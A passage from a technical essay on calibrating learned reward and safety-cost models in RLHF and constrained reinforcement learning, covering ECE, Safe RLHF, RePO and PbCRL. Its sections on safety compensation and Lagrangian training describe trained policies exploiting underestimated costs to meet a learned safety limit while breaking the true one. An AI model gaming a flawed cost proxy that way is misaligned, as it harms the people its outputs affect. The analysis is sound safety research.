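A comes before B in three of the rankings: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. The model gives these a total probability of 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2, which is correct, and its probabilities for the other two pairs are also correctly 1/2. But the model's probability is twice the true one for two of the rankings and half the true one for the other four. It also gives B a 1/6 probability of coming first, when the true probability is 1/3.

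A reward model with one score per answer can't make this exact mistake. If it predicts 50% for every pair, the three scores must be equal, and Plackett–Luce then gives every order a probability of 1/6. But it can make the reverse mistake. Suppose A, B and C are a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing answer to a political question, and people's rankings follow the last column of the table. A reward model with equal scores then predicts that B is the favourite of a third of people, when the true figure is a sixth. No test on pairs would reveal this error, because the model is calibrated on every pair.

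Thies and colleagues found a similar failure in real data, using rankings of German political parties from a survey of 170 people and rankings of films by 602 viewers. Separate classifiers for each pair of items gave well-calibrated probabilities, but when they converted those probabilities into Plackett–Luce scores, the resulting rankings were poorly calibrated.

A model that is calibrated on every set of three answers must also be calibrated on pairs. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend testing pairs first, which takes little work, and moving to longer rankings only if the result is acceptable. They treat an ECE above 0.1 on pairs as a clear sign that longer rankings will be uncalibrated too.

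The ECE becomes less informative as rankings get longer. Fifteen films can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, so almost every predicted probability is tiny and differs little from the observed frequency in absolute terms. Even when Thies and colleagues kept only the most common rankings, enough to cover 95% of the film data, the ECE was close to zero for almost any model. They suggest using measures based on ratios instead, which would treat a prediction of 0.00002 for an event with probability 0.00001 as a twofold error.

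### A test on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues tested the existing reward models on the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2 that were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each prompt in this benchmark comes with four responses, one of them correct. They left out two models that were trained differently, because the scores of those models don't translate into these probabilities. They also left out a category of prompts with several correct answers. The remaining categories were factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and "focus", which tests whether a model notices that a response is off-topic.

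For each prompt, they converted the four scores into the probability that each response is the best one. They then pooled the predictions for all four positions, sorted them into ten equal-width bins, and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of responses in that bin that were correct.

The correlation between calibration and accuracy was strongest for the overall leaderboard score, though not perfect. Some correlation is expected, because greater accuracy can by itself improve the calibration of an overconfident model. If a model's average confidence in its top-scoring response is 90% but it is right 70% of the time, its calibration gap is at least 20 percentage points. Raising its accuracy to 85% without changing its confidence reduces that minimum to 5 points.

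The link between good calibration and high accuracy was strongest in the safety and focus categories, and weakest in mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that a response can be more or less safe, or more or less on topic, so a model's confidence can rise gradually with the response's quality. In mathematics, one small mistake makes the whole answer wrong. This explanation is plausible but untested. The result concerns how the models compare with one another across the benchmark, so it does not show that they are well calibrated on safety prompts.

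The design also gives a smaller ECE than testing only the favourite response would. Suppose a model always gives its favourite a probability of 90% and the other three responses 3.3% each, and the favourite is correct 75% of the time. The gap for the favourite is 15 percentage points. Each of the others is correct 8.3% of the time, a gap of 5 points, and they make up three quarters of the predictions. The pooled ECE is 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075, half the error on the favourite. The pooled ECE therefore isn't directly comparable to an ECE measured on pairs.

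The paper's appendix also appears to give the wrong formula for the probabilities. Plackett–Luce uses the exponentials of a Bradley–Terry model's scores, but the appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the raw scores. For scores of 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials give 71%, 26% and 4%, while the raw scores give 60%, 40% and 0%. A negative raw score could even produce a negative probability. This may be only a notation error, since the paper mentions exponentials elsewhere, but the ECE values would mean little if the code followed the printed formula.

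RewardBench 2 also labels each response as correct or incorrect, so, as with majority labels, a reward model that perfectly predicts a split among raters can look underconfident.

Thies and colleagues leave open whether better-calibrated reward models produce better policies. Zhou and Biyik's experiments suggest that the link may be weak in some settings. Their five methods differed markedly in how well they predicted held-out preferences, but policies trained on the resulting rewards performed about equally well across 12 simulated tasks. However, the policies learned from fixed recordings of behaviour, and where those recordings show expert behaviour, a policy can do well by imitating it while making little use of the reward.

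### Measuring the uncertainty of the scores

A predicted preference of 60% can mean that people are split 60 to 40, or that the model has seen too little data to tell. Some reward models therefore give each score an interval. If A scores 2 ± 0.4 and B scores 1 ± 0.4, the central prediction is that people prefer A with probability σ(1), or 73%. The smallest plausible difference between the scores is 0.2 and the largest is 1.8, so the probability lies between 55% and 86%.

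*RewardUQ* measures the calibration of such intervals with a one-sided version of the ECE. The upper limit adds to the error only when the observed frequency is above it, and the lower limit only when the frequency is below it. A model could get a perfect result by always answering "between 0% and 100%", so the benchmark also checks whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful. It calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two scores don't overlap, as in the example. With w for the share of correct predictions, CT for the share that are confident and correct, and CF for the share that are confident and wrong, its ranking score is

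CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw).

At α = 1 this is CT − CF. At α = 0 it compares how often the model is confident when it is right and when it is wrong, and ignores overall accuracy. The benchmark uses α = 0.2.

The paper compares four methods on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. No method was best in every case. The starting model mattered more than the method, and methods that train only a small final layer did much better when the underlying language model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The ECE was mostly below 0.10 and the interval error mostly below 0.04. In the detailed calibration plots, the smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and those further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

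These figures probably make the methods look slightly better than they are. The researchers chose each method's settings on a validation set, considering only settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 there. The validation labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, so the researchers selected models for agreement with an AI's preferences rather than directly with people's.

### How many labels each pair needs

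A reliability curve needs only one label per pair, because the curve averages the labels within each bin. Measuring the error on individual pairs takes more than one. With one label each, a bin predicted at 70% would look the same whether annotators split 70–30 on every pair, or unanimously chose the response the model prefers on 70% of pairs and unanimously rejected it on the other 30%.

With several raters per pair, researchers can compare the prediction p̂ with the observed share of votes. But that share is only an estimate of the true share p*. If n raters label a pair, the expected squared error is

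(p̂ − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)/n.

The second term remains even if the prediction is perfect. For a pair on which people split 70 to 30, it is 0.21 with one rater, 0.07 with three and 0.042 with five. Halpern and colleagues point out that minimising the squared error is still sound, because this term doesn't depend on the model. But the size of the measured error is misleading, because an ensemble might meet a target of 0.01 for its true error and still have a measured error of 0.08 with three raters per pair.

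Researchers can correct for this if they have at least two raters for each pair. If s is the observed share, s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the second term, and they can subtract its average from the measured error. With a single rater, the formula divides by zero and the measured error is just the Brier score, so researchers can't tell how much of the error comes from the model and how much from disagreement among people.

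### Errors hidden in subgroups

Pooling can also hide a group of prompts on which the model is badly calibrated. Suppose a reward model predicts with 80% confidence which response raters will prefer in each of 1,000 pairs, of which 900 are about everyday topics and 100 are about medicine. Raters agree with the prediction on 738 of the everyday pairs (82%) and 62 of the medical ones (62%). They agree on 800 pairs in total, so the pooled ECE is 0, even though the model is slightly underconfident on everyday topics and badly overconfident on medicine.

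Computing the ECE within each group before averaging prevents this cancellation. With the same bins, the average of the groups' errors, weighted by group size, is never smaller than the pooled error. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036. *RewardUQ* calculates its measures within each of RewardBench's four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and then averages them. An average of 0.036 still looks small, so anyone who plans to use the model for medical questions needs the ECE for medicine alone.

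The groups can consist of raters as well as prompts. A model's predictions can match the overall vote shares on every topic but overestimate how often older raters prefer the higher-scored response and underestimate how often younger raters do. Detecting this error requires a record of who gave each label.

Calibration estimates are imprecise for small groups. With 100 medical pairs, the standard error of the observed share is about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 18 points is unlikely to be chance. With 10 pairs, the standard error is about 13 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of miscalibration. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If researchers test a perfectly calibrated model on 100 groups at the 5% significance level, they should expect about five groups to look miscalibrated.

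## Order, zero point and size in a learned safety cost

Calibration tests check the probabilities that a model assigns to people's judgements, but a safety limit applies to the average of the model's cost scores. That average is meaningful only if the model's zero lies where people draw the line between safe and unsafe, and its scores grow in proportion to the harm. Comparisons between outputs are good evidence about which output is worse, but they provide no evidence about where the zero should lie and very little about the size of the worst costs.

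### Comparisons leave the zero point open

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number k to every cost leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose a model gives three responses costs of −2, −1 and 1. Costs of 8, 9 and 11 would fit any set of comparisons equally well. With a limit of 0, two of the responses pass under the first set of costs and none pass under the second. Since raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, k can also differ from one prompt to the next.

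An undetermined zero point is usually harmless in a reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that the exact choice probabilities for all pairs of runs determine each run's total reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test, under which ambiguity in the data is a problem only if two functions that fit the data equally well lead to different results in the intended use. It is a problem for a cost limit, because adding k to every response's cost raises every policy's average cost by k and so can change which policies are allowed.

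*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that the zero point of a learned reward can also matter when runs vary in length. If raters compare driving clips of equal length, adding 1 to the reward of every step changes none of their predicted choices. But it adds 100 to the total for a trip of 100 steps and only 50 for a trip of 50 steps, so training now favours longer trips. Costs summed over the steps of a run have the same problem.

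### How Safe RLHF sets the zero

Dai and colleagues fixed the zero with the safety labels that their crowdworkers gave to each response. Let C be the cost of a response, and let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. For a pair in which raters found response h more harmful than response l, Dai and colleagues minimise the average of

−log σ(C(h) − C(l)) − log σ(s_h · C(h)) − log σ(s_l · C(l)).

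The first term is the usual comparison loss, which pushes the two costs apart and doesn't change if a constant is added to both. The other two terms push the costs of responses labelled harmful above zero and those of responses labelled harmless below it, so moving all the costs up or down now makes the fit worse. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary and has a cost of 0. Li and colleagues do the same for control tasks, with a hypothetical run whose true cost equals the safety limit.

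If a model fitted the labels perfectly, σ(C) would be the share of raters who call a response unsafe. A cost of 0 would mean 50%, a cost of 3 would mean 95%, and a cost of −3 would mean 5%. The cost would then measure how widely raters agree that a response is unsafe, rather than how bad the harm is. A crude joke that 99% of raters label unsafe would have a cost of 4.6, while a subtly wrong dose of medicine that only 60% recognise as dangerous would have a cost of 0.4.

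The comparison term adds some information about severity, but the same costs must also fit the labels. Suppose 95% of raters label response A unsafe, 95% label B unsafe, and 95% say that A is more harmful. Matching the label rates requires a cost of about 3 for both responses, which leaves no room for the gap of about 3 needed to match the comparisons. The loss is lowest at costs of about 4.6 for A and 2.3 for B. The model then gives A a 99% chance of being labelled unsafe, B a 91% chance, and A a 91% chance of being judged more harmful. All three probabilities should be 95%, and they stay wrong even with unlimited data.

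In practice both kinds of data seem to help. When Dai and colleagues used the scores of a plain safety classifier as the cost, the policy's harmlessness improved much less. Without the labels, they could not adjust the weight on cost during training, so they tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. None did as well as the adjustable weight when GPT-4 judged the results.

Their cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly over three rounds of training. In the first round, the models put 96% of responses on the correct side of zero. The researchers then added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the figure was 85% to 86% in the next two rounds. These results cover order and the zero point, but the paper doesn't test whether a response with a cost of 8 is twice as harmful as one with a cost of 4.

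### The size of rare, severe costs

The earlier delivery robot exceeded its limit because the cost model underestimated the cost of its worst trip. Now suppose a robot makes five kinds of trip equally often, and its average cost must not exceed 25.

| Trip | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 130 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 12 |

Again the order is correct and the unsafe robot appears to meet the limit. The closest comparison involving the fifth trip has a gap of 122 under the true costs and 32 under the learned ones. Even with a gap of 32, the model predicts that raters will misjudge the pair only about once in 79 trillion comparisons. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true costs, no feasible calibration test would find a fault.

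Safety labels don't distinguish the two columns either. If raters label a trip unsafe when its cost exceeds 25, the first four trips are safe and the fifth is unsafe in both columns. Li and colleagues make the general point that a cost model can rank and classify every run correctly and still get the constraint wrong.

The two columns imply different probabilities, so enough comparisons could distinguish them. With n comparisons of one pair, the estimated gap between the two costs has a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters pick the worse option. The table below gives the number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 1.

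| True gap | Probability of picking the worse option | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 4 | 98% | 57 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3,000 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 163,000 |

These numbers hold only if raters never press the wrong button. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, a gap of 8 takes about half a million comparisons instead of 3,000, because the random answers make the few informative disagreements hard to detect.

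Comparisons could reveal the size of the fifth cost if the data also contained trips with costs of 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 128. Raters would often disagree about trips with similar costs, which would make each small gap measurable, and the small gaps add up to the large one. But a robot that either arrives safely or falls down a staircase doesn't produce trips with these intermediate costs.

Small errors in near-certain probabilities can matter even for predicting preferences. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers two models that both give option C a 2% chance of beating option B. The first model gives option A a 99.99% chance of beating C, and the second gives it 98.01%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model then gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B, and the second gives it only 50%. The two-point difference in A's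 chance of beating C would barely change the expected calibration error, but it corresponds to a score gap between A and C of 9.2 in the first model and 3.9 in the second.

The problem is worse when each comparison appears only once. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) describes a grid on which an agent must avoid orange and red squares, with red only slightly worse than orange. An expert ranks three routes, and the first is far better than the other two. The comparisons give the order of the routes but don't show that the first gap is much bigger than the second. The paper therefore proposes a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the margins between options can differ.

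When the data don't determine the size of a cost, the details of training do. For a pair on which raters always agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the costs grows, but more and more slowly. Raising the fifth cost from 40 to 130 would improve the loss on its closest comparison by about 0.00000000000001, so the final value depends mostly on when training stops. It also depends on any penalty for large scores. In their second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues added a penalty of 0.01 times the squared cost to make training more stable. For any response that every rater labels unsafe, whether an insult or a working plan for a bomb, this penalty and the label term alone would balance at a cost of about 2.8.

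Li and colleagues argue that the learned cost is more likely to be too low than too high, because Bradley–Terry training tends to produce a symmetric distribution of costs, while true costs have a long upper tail. They propose a "dead zone" in the loss that pushes the costs of unsafe runs higher.

### Average cost, chance of harm and every single output

How much these errors matter depends on what the constraint says.

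| Constraint | Condition | What the cost model must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average cost is at most d | The zero point and the size of the costs |
| Probability of harm | At most a share δ of outputs is unsafe | How many outputs lie on each side of the line |
| Every output | No output is unsafe | The side of the line on which each output lies |

In the robot example, one trip in five costs more than 25 in both columns. A rule that allows at most 5% of trips to be unsafe would therefore reject the policy whether it used the learned costs or the true ones. The rule's weakness is that it treats a trip that costs 26 the same as one that costs 130.

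A constraint on the probability of harm can also use calibration directly. If σ(C) is a calibrated probability that a rater labels an output unsafe, then its average over a policy's outputs equals the share of those outputs that raters would label unsafe. Engineers could limit this average instead of the average of C. But the calibration has to hold on the outputs of the policy being trained, not just on a test set from an earlier policy.

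Safe RLHF limits the expected cost, but Chittepu and colleagues point out that it doesn't formally guarantee meeting this limit. Their own method, HC-RLHF, aims to provide that guarantee. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the use of an average, because it can hide rare but severe harms. It instead compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before training. Ideally the new policy's cost would be no higher at any quantile, so that its median response, its worst 10% and its worst 1% are all at least as safe as before. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, depends only on the order of the costs, so getting the size of the fifth trip wrong would not affect it.

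Chittepu and colleagues train with a looser condition, which adds up the improvements over all quantiles and requires the sum to reach a minimum, without subtracting any deterioration. If every response used to cost 5, and a new policy's responses cost −10 nine times in ten and 50 otherwise, the improvements add up to 13.5 even though the worst tenth has become far worse. They acknowledge that the sum doesn't certify dominance. They let engineers give more weight to the upper quantiles, which reduces this problem but makes the result depend on the sizes of the largest costs again.

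### Safety compensation

An average also lets very safe outputs offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a language model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe.

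The trade looks even worse when the costs are converted to probabilities. If σ(C) is the chance that a rater labels a response unsafe, lowering one response's cost from −5 to −10 reduces that chance from 0.7% to almost zero. In the average cost, this offsets raising another response's cost from 0 to 5, which increases its chance of being labeled unsafe from 50% to 99.3%. A policy can therefore satisfy the limit on average cost by making its refusals more emphatic.

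Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) before averaging. Negative costs count as zero, so they can't offset anything, and the average is zero only if the policy never produces an output with a positive cost. The policy then maximises

E[R] − λ · E[max(C, 0)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the reward and λ is the weight on unsafe outputs. In Safe RLHF the corresponding weight falls whenever the average cost is under the limit. In RePO it can only rise, up to a fixed cap. At each training step, the responses with costs of zero or less count only towards helpfulness, and the rest count towards both helpfulness and safety.

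In one experiment, Peng and colleagues chose training prompts on which the language model Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not improve safety further because the constraint was already satisfied. Late in training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

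They also compared finished models, and included SACPO, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The first two result columns use the cost model of Dai and colleagues on one test set. For the last column, GPT-4o scored responses to a different set of prompts, and those scoring above 5 out of 10 counted as safe.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Cost of 0 or less | Safe according to GPT-4o |
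|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B is the clearest case of compensation. Its average cost is almost 7 points below the limit of 0, yet 23% of its responses have a positive cost. RePO cuts this share to 9%, and the reward model scores RePO's responses as slightly more helpful than the starting model's.

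Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train and evaluate the RePO policies, so the first two columns could partly reflect its errors. GPT-4o's ratings, a separate check, also favour RePO on both models. But they reverse the order of Safe RLHF and SACPO on Alpaca-7B, so the cost model does not reliably rank the methods. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the max(C, 0) step alone, but other settings also differed. For Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained their own at less than half of RePO's learning rate. The experiments support the claim that compensation happens, but they are weaker evidence about how much of the improvement comes from removing it.

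RePO is also less sensitive to the size of costs, but more sensitive to the zero point. For the robot, whose cost limit is 25, the average of max(C − 25, 0) is 21 under the true costs and 3 under the learned ones. Both averages are above zero, so both rule out the policy. But if the cost model gives a harmful response a cost of −0.1, RePO applies no safety penalty to it and trains the policy to make such responses more rewarding. The cost models of Dai and colleagues gave 4% to 15% of test responses a cost with the wrong sign, so a policy that avoided all positive costs could still produce harmful responses.

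### What a fixed margin can correct

Engineers might avoid these difficulties by setting a stricter limit than they need. Dai and colleagues did this in their second and third rounds, when they required an average cost of at most −3 instead of 0. Their crowdworkers judged 53% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after the third round. The rounds also added new data and new adversarial prompts, so the margin can't explain the whole drop, but limiting the average cost clearly didn't prevent a large improvement.

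A margin corrects a uniform error. If every learned cost is 2 points too low, lowering the limit by 2 removes the error exactly. A margin also works when the errors vary, as long as the engineers know the most that the learned average cost can fall below the true average for any policy that training might reach.

It can't correct an error that depends on the kind of risk a policy takes. Suppose a slower robot has a true cost of 12 on every trip, and the model predicts this correctly. This robot and the one in the table both have a learned average of 12, but the slower robot's true average is 12 and the other's is 30. No limit on the learned average can exclude the dangerous robot without also excluding the safe one. The error also has no obvious upper bound. If the true cost of the fifth trip is 1,000 and the model still predicts 40, the true average is 204 and the learned average is still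 12.

A margin also does little to stop low-cost responses from offsetting harmful ones. If half of a policy's responses have a cost of −10 and the other half a cost of 4, the average is −3 even though half are harmful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that all costs lie between −M and M for some constant M. Under that assumption, an average of at most −m guarantees only that the share of responses with positive costs is at most 1 − m/M. With M = 20 and a margin of 3, that share can be as high as 85%. Actual policies do much better than this worst case, but the Safe RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B would have easily met a limit of −3 even though nearly a quarter of its responses had positive costs.

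The right margin also depends on the scale of the scores, which can change whenever engineers retrain the cost model. To choose a margin, they need to know how much harm the worst outputs do, for example from repair bills, injury records or severity ratings. More comparisons of the same kind would mostly confirm that a crash is worse than a late delivery, without showing how much worse.

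## How a wrong cost estimate leads a trained agent into unsafe behaviour

When a cost model underestimates costs, training can settle on a policy whose estimated cost is exactly at the safety limit but whose true cost exceeds it.

### How training uses up the gap

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose a speed v. Its reward per trip is 20v − v², which rises up to a speed of 10. Its true average cost is 3v, and the safety limit on that cost is 12, so it should drive no faster than 4. The engineers don't know the true cost, and their cost model has learned 2v. The model still ranks every pair of speeds correctly by cost.

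Training with a Lagrange multiplier repeats two steps. The policy adapts to the current weight λ on cost by choosing the speed that maximises 20v − v² − λ · 2v, which is v = 10 − λ. Then the weight changes in proportion to the distance between the learned cost and the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.25 · (learned cost − 12)).

| Round | Weight λ | Speed | Learned cost | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
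| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 96 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 91 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 13 | 19.5 | 87.75 |
| End | 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 84 |

At first the learned cost is above the limit of 12, so λ rises and the robot slows down. At a speed of 6 the learned cost equals the limit and λ stops changing. The true cost at that speed is 18, which is 6 over the limit. This overshoot equals the amount by which the model underestimates the cost of the final policy.

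The same thing happens to a robot that starts out safe. With λ = 6 it drives at 4, and its true cost is exactly at the limit of 12, but its learned cost is only 8. Because the learned cost is below the limit, training lowers λ to 5, and the robot speeds up to 5. This continues until it too drives at 6.

The overshoot depends only on the model's error at the end of training. At a speed of 2 the model is 2 too low, so a check on slow trips would show only a third of the final error. A policy can also drift towards behaviour whose cost the model underestimates especially badly, because such behaviour gains reward at little learned cost. However, an underestimate does no harm if the limit never constrains the policy. If the pavement were so crowded that the best speed was 3, the learned cost would be 6, the true cost would be 9, and λ would stay at zero.

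### The overshoot in simulated robots

In a real application nobody can measure the overshoot directly, because nobody knows the true cost. Li and colleagues therefore used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with known costs. In three, a simulated body (HalfCheetah, Walker2d or Humanoid) has to run as fast as possible, and each time step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. In the other three, a small robot has to reach a target (Goal), push a box to a target (Push) or press the correct button (Button), and each collision adds 1 to the cost.

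Li and colleagues' plain cost model learns from comparisons and safety labels in the same way as Safe RLHF. A program generated these comparisons and labels from the true costs. The table gives the true cost, averaged over five random seeds, of policies trained on the plain model, on the cost model of PbCRL (their proposed method), and on the true costs.

| Task | Limit | Plain model | PbCRL | True costs |
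|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 4.82 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 4.88 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 5.03 |
| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 38.25 |

The policies trained with the plain model exceeded the true cost limit by 35% on Goal, 20% on Push and 27% on Button. Their learned costs were 0.12, 1.62 and −0.51, against a learned limit of 0. The Button policy therefore met the learned constraint and the Goal policy very nearly did, although both broke the true one. The Push policy's learned cost was still somewhat too high, so part of its excess true cost may come from incomplete training.

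Training on the true costs also ended slightly above the limit on Goal and Push, so some of the overshoot comes from the training procedure itself. Compared with that baseline, the cost model accounts for about 6 of the 7 points of overshoot on Goal.

The evidence from the running tasks is weaker. The agent stayed within the cost limit on Walker2d, and it exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah and Humanoid by less than the reported spread between seeds, which was about 2. However, when Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 on every task, the agent trained with the plain model exceeded it on all six, with costs from 20.43 on Walker2d to 28.21 on Push.

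A cost model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how safe the resulting policy was. On Button, the plain model was 82% accurate and PbCRL's was 80%, but the plain model's policy exceeded the cost limit by more than 10, while PbCRL's policy stayed below the limit.

PbCRL's safety came with some loss of reward. Its policies earned almost as much as those trained on the true costs on Goal (23.41 against 23.50) and Button (8.73 against 8.96). On Push they earned 3.20, compared with 4.77 for training on the true costs and 4.09 for the plain model.

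### Why the plain model's costs are too low

Li and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the plain model learning a roughly symmetric cost distribution when the true costs have a long upper tail. In 5,000 sampled runs of the Goal task, the average true cost was above the limit, while the plain model's average was below it.

Comparisons show how much two runs differ in cost only if the labels sometimes disagree. Here they never do, because the program always picks the run with the lower true cost. It prefers a run with 20 collisions to one with 21 as reliably as to one with 200. The model can still learn something about the size of the difference, because it adds up the costs of individual steps. If it gives every collision a similar cost, a run with many collisions gets a large total.

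PbCRL, short for Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning, changes the loss for runs that carry an unsafe label. In the plain model, an unsafe run with learned cost C adds −log σ(C) to the loss. PbCRL replaces this term with

−log σ(C − δ), where δ > 0,

and leaves the loss for safe runs as it was. An unsafe run now needs a cost well above δ, rather than well above 0, before its loss becomes small. Li and colleagues call the range from 0 to δ the dead zone.

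Suppose a cost model gives every safe run a cost of −1 and every unsafe run a cost of 1. A policy then meets the learned limit of 0 as long as no more than half of its runs are unsafe. If the dead zone raises the cost of unsafe runs to 2, at most a third of the runs can be unsafe.

Li and colleagues prove that, at any point in training, the dead-zone loss gives an unsafe run a higher cost than the plain loss does. A larger share of runs therefore lies above any given positive cost, which is what they mean by a heavier tail. But the theorem doesn't show that the new tail is correct, and it considers only the safety loss, one run at a time. In that setting, the dead-zone cost minus δ follows the same update rule as the plain cost but starts δ lower and stays below it, so the dead zone raises each cost by less than δ. With δ = 1, the cost rises by less than 1 whether a run has one collision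 too many or a hundred. Adding the same amount to every unsafe run's cost would satisfy the theorem but leave the gaps between mild and severe runs unchanged.

The theorem therefore can't explain the full improvement in the experiments, where other parts of the method also affect the costs. One of these is a term that encourages the model to spread its costs apart, to give the policy a clearer signal. It subtracts a multiple of the variance of the learned costs, divided by the entropy of the preference labels, from the loss. Without this term, the Goal policy had a cost of 24.8 halfway through training instead of 18.4, and it finished with a reward of 20.7 instead of 23.4 at almost the same cost. With ten times the usual weight on the term, the final reward fell to 6.5. The term could also harm calibration, because it encourages wider gaps between costs than the comparisons justify, which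 can make the predicted preferences overconfident. Li and colleagues report the model's accuracy, but not its calibration on pairs.

### Matching predicted and observed violations

PbCRL trains its cost model in two stages, using 18,000 queries on runs recorded in advance and then 2,000 on runs of the policy during training. With each new batch of labels, it adjusts δ to minimise the squared difference between the share of runs with a positive learned cost and the share labelled unsafe. If 30 of 100 runs are unsafe but the model gives only 20 a positive cost, it underestimates the risk and δ should rise. If it gives 40 a positive cost, δ should fall. The share with a positive learned cost changes only in jumps, so its gradient with respect to δ is zero almost everywhere, and an implementation has to approximate that gradient.

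This second stage helps with distribution shift because its labels cover the policy's current behaviour. Without it, the true cost ended at 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, above the limit on each task. With it, the costs were 18.50 and 34.86. The comparison removes both the new labels and the adjustment of δ, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Matching the two shares calibrates the model only on average. If the model wrongly puts ten safe runs above zero and ten unsafe runs below it, the errors cancel and δ stays the same. The shares also don't measure how bad the unsafe runs are. For the earlier robot with five kinds of trip, the predicted and observed violation rates are both 20%, so PbCRL would leave δ unchanged even though the model badly underestimates the cost of the worst trip.

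### How far the evidence for PbCRL goes

Li and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance to measure how well a model recovers the cost distribution. This distance reflects how far the costs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. PbCRL's distances were smaller than the plain model's: 16.8 against 42.7 on Goal, 20.3 against 36.5 on Push, and 44.3 against 78.8 on Button.

| δ | Goal: distance | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Push: distance | Push: true cost (limit 35) |
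|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 28.05 | 36.1 | 42.50 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 | 27.46 | 35.8 | 40.26 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 18.50 | 20.3 | 34.86 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 16.49 | 23.6 | 30.91 |

A small dead zone barely helps, but at δ = 2 the distances grow again and the policies give up reward to stay further below the limit than necessary. The model with δ = 2 was nevertheless the most accurate of the four on Goal, at 88%. Li and colleagues can tell that δ = 1 is the best of these values because the simulator supplies the true costs. Engineers working with human judgements would have to rely on the violation rates.

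Within each of the three navigation tasks, a smaller distance was associated with a final cost closer to the limit. But the shape of the distribution can't fully explain the final costs. Li and colleagues also tested two simulated highway tasks with a limit of 0.1. In one of them, where a car has to get past a blocked road, the distances were nearly equal, at 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the plain model. Yet PbCRL's policy had a cost of 0.07, while the policy trained on the plain model exceeded the limit.

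Li and colleagues also tried a fixed margin, training the plain model on Goal with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. They report that this reduced the true cost but gave a worse trade-off between reward and safety than PbCRL. They argue that engineers often can't do this, because the true limit is only implicit in people's labels. This objection is only partly convincing, because engineers can still lower the learned limit, as Dai and colleagues did. They don't know how much to lower it, but someone who has to choose δ before training faces the same problem.

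All the control experiments use error-free labels generated by a program, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. When they corrupted 10% of the preference labels on Goal, PbCRL's distance rose from 16.8 to 36.8, close to the plain model's 42.7 with clean labels. At 30% it was 82.8, slightly worse than the plain model's 79.6. These tests measure the learned distribution, not the true cost of policies trained on noisy labels.

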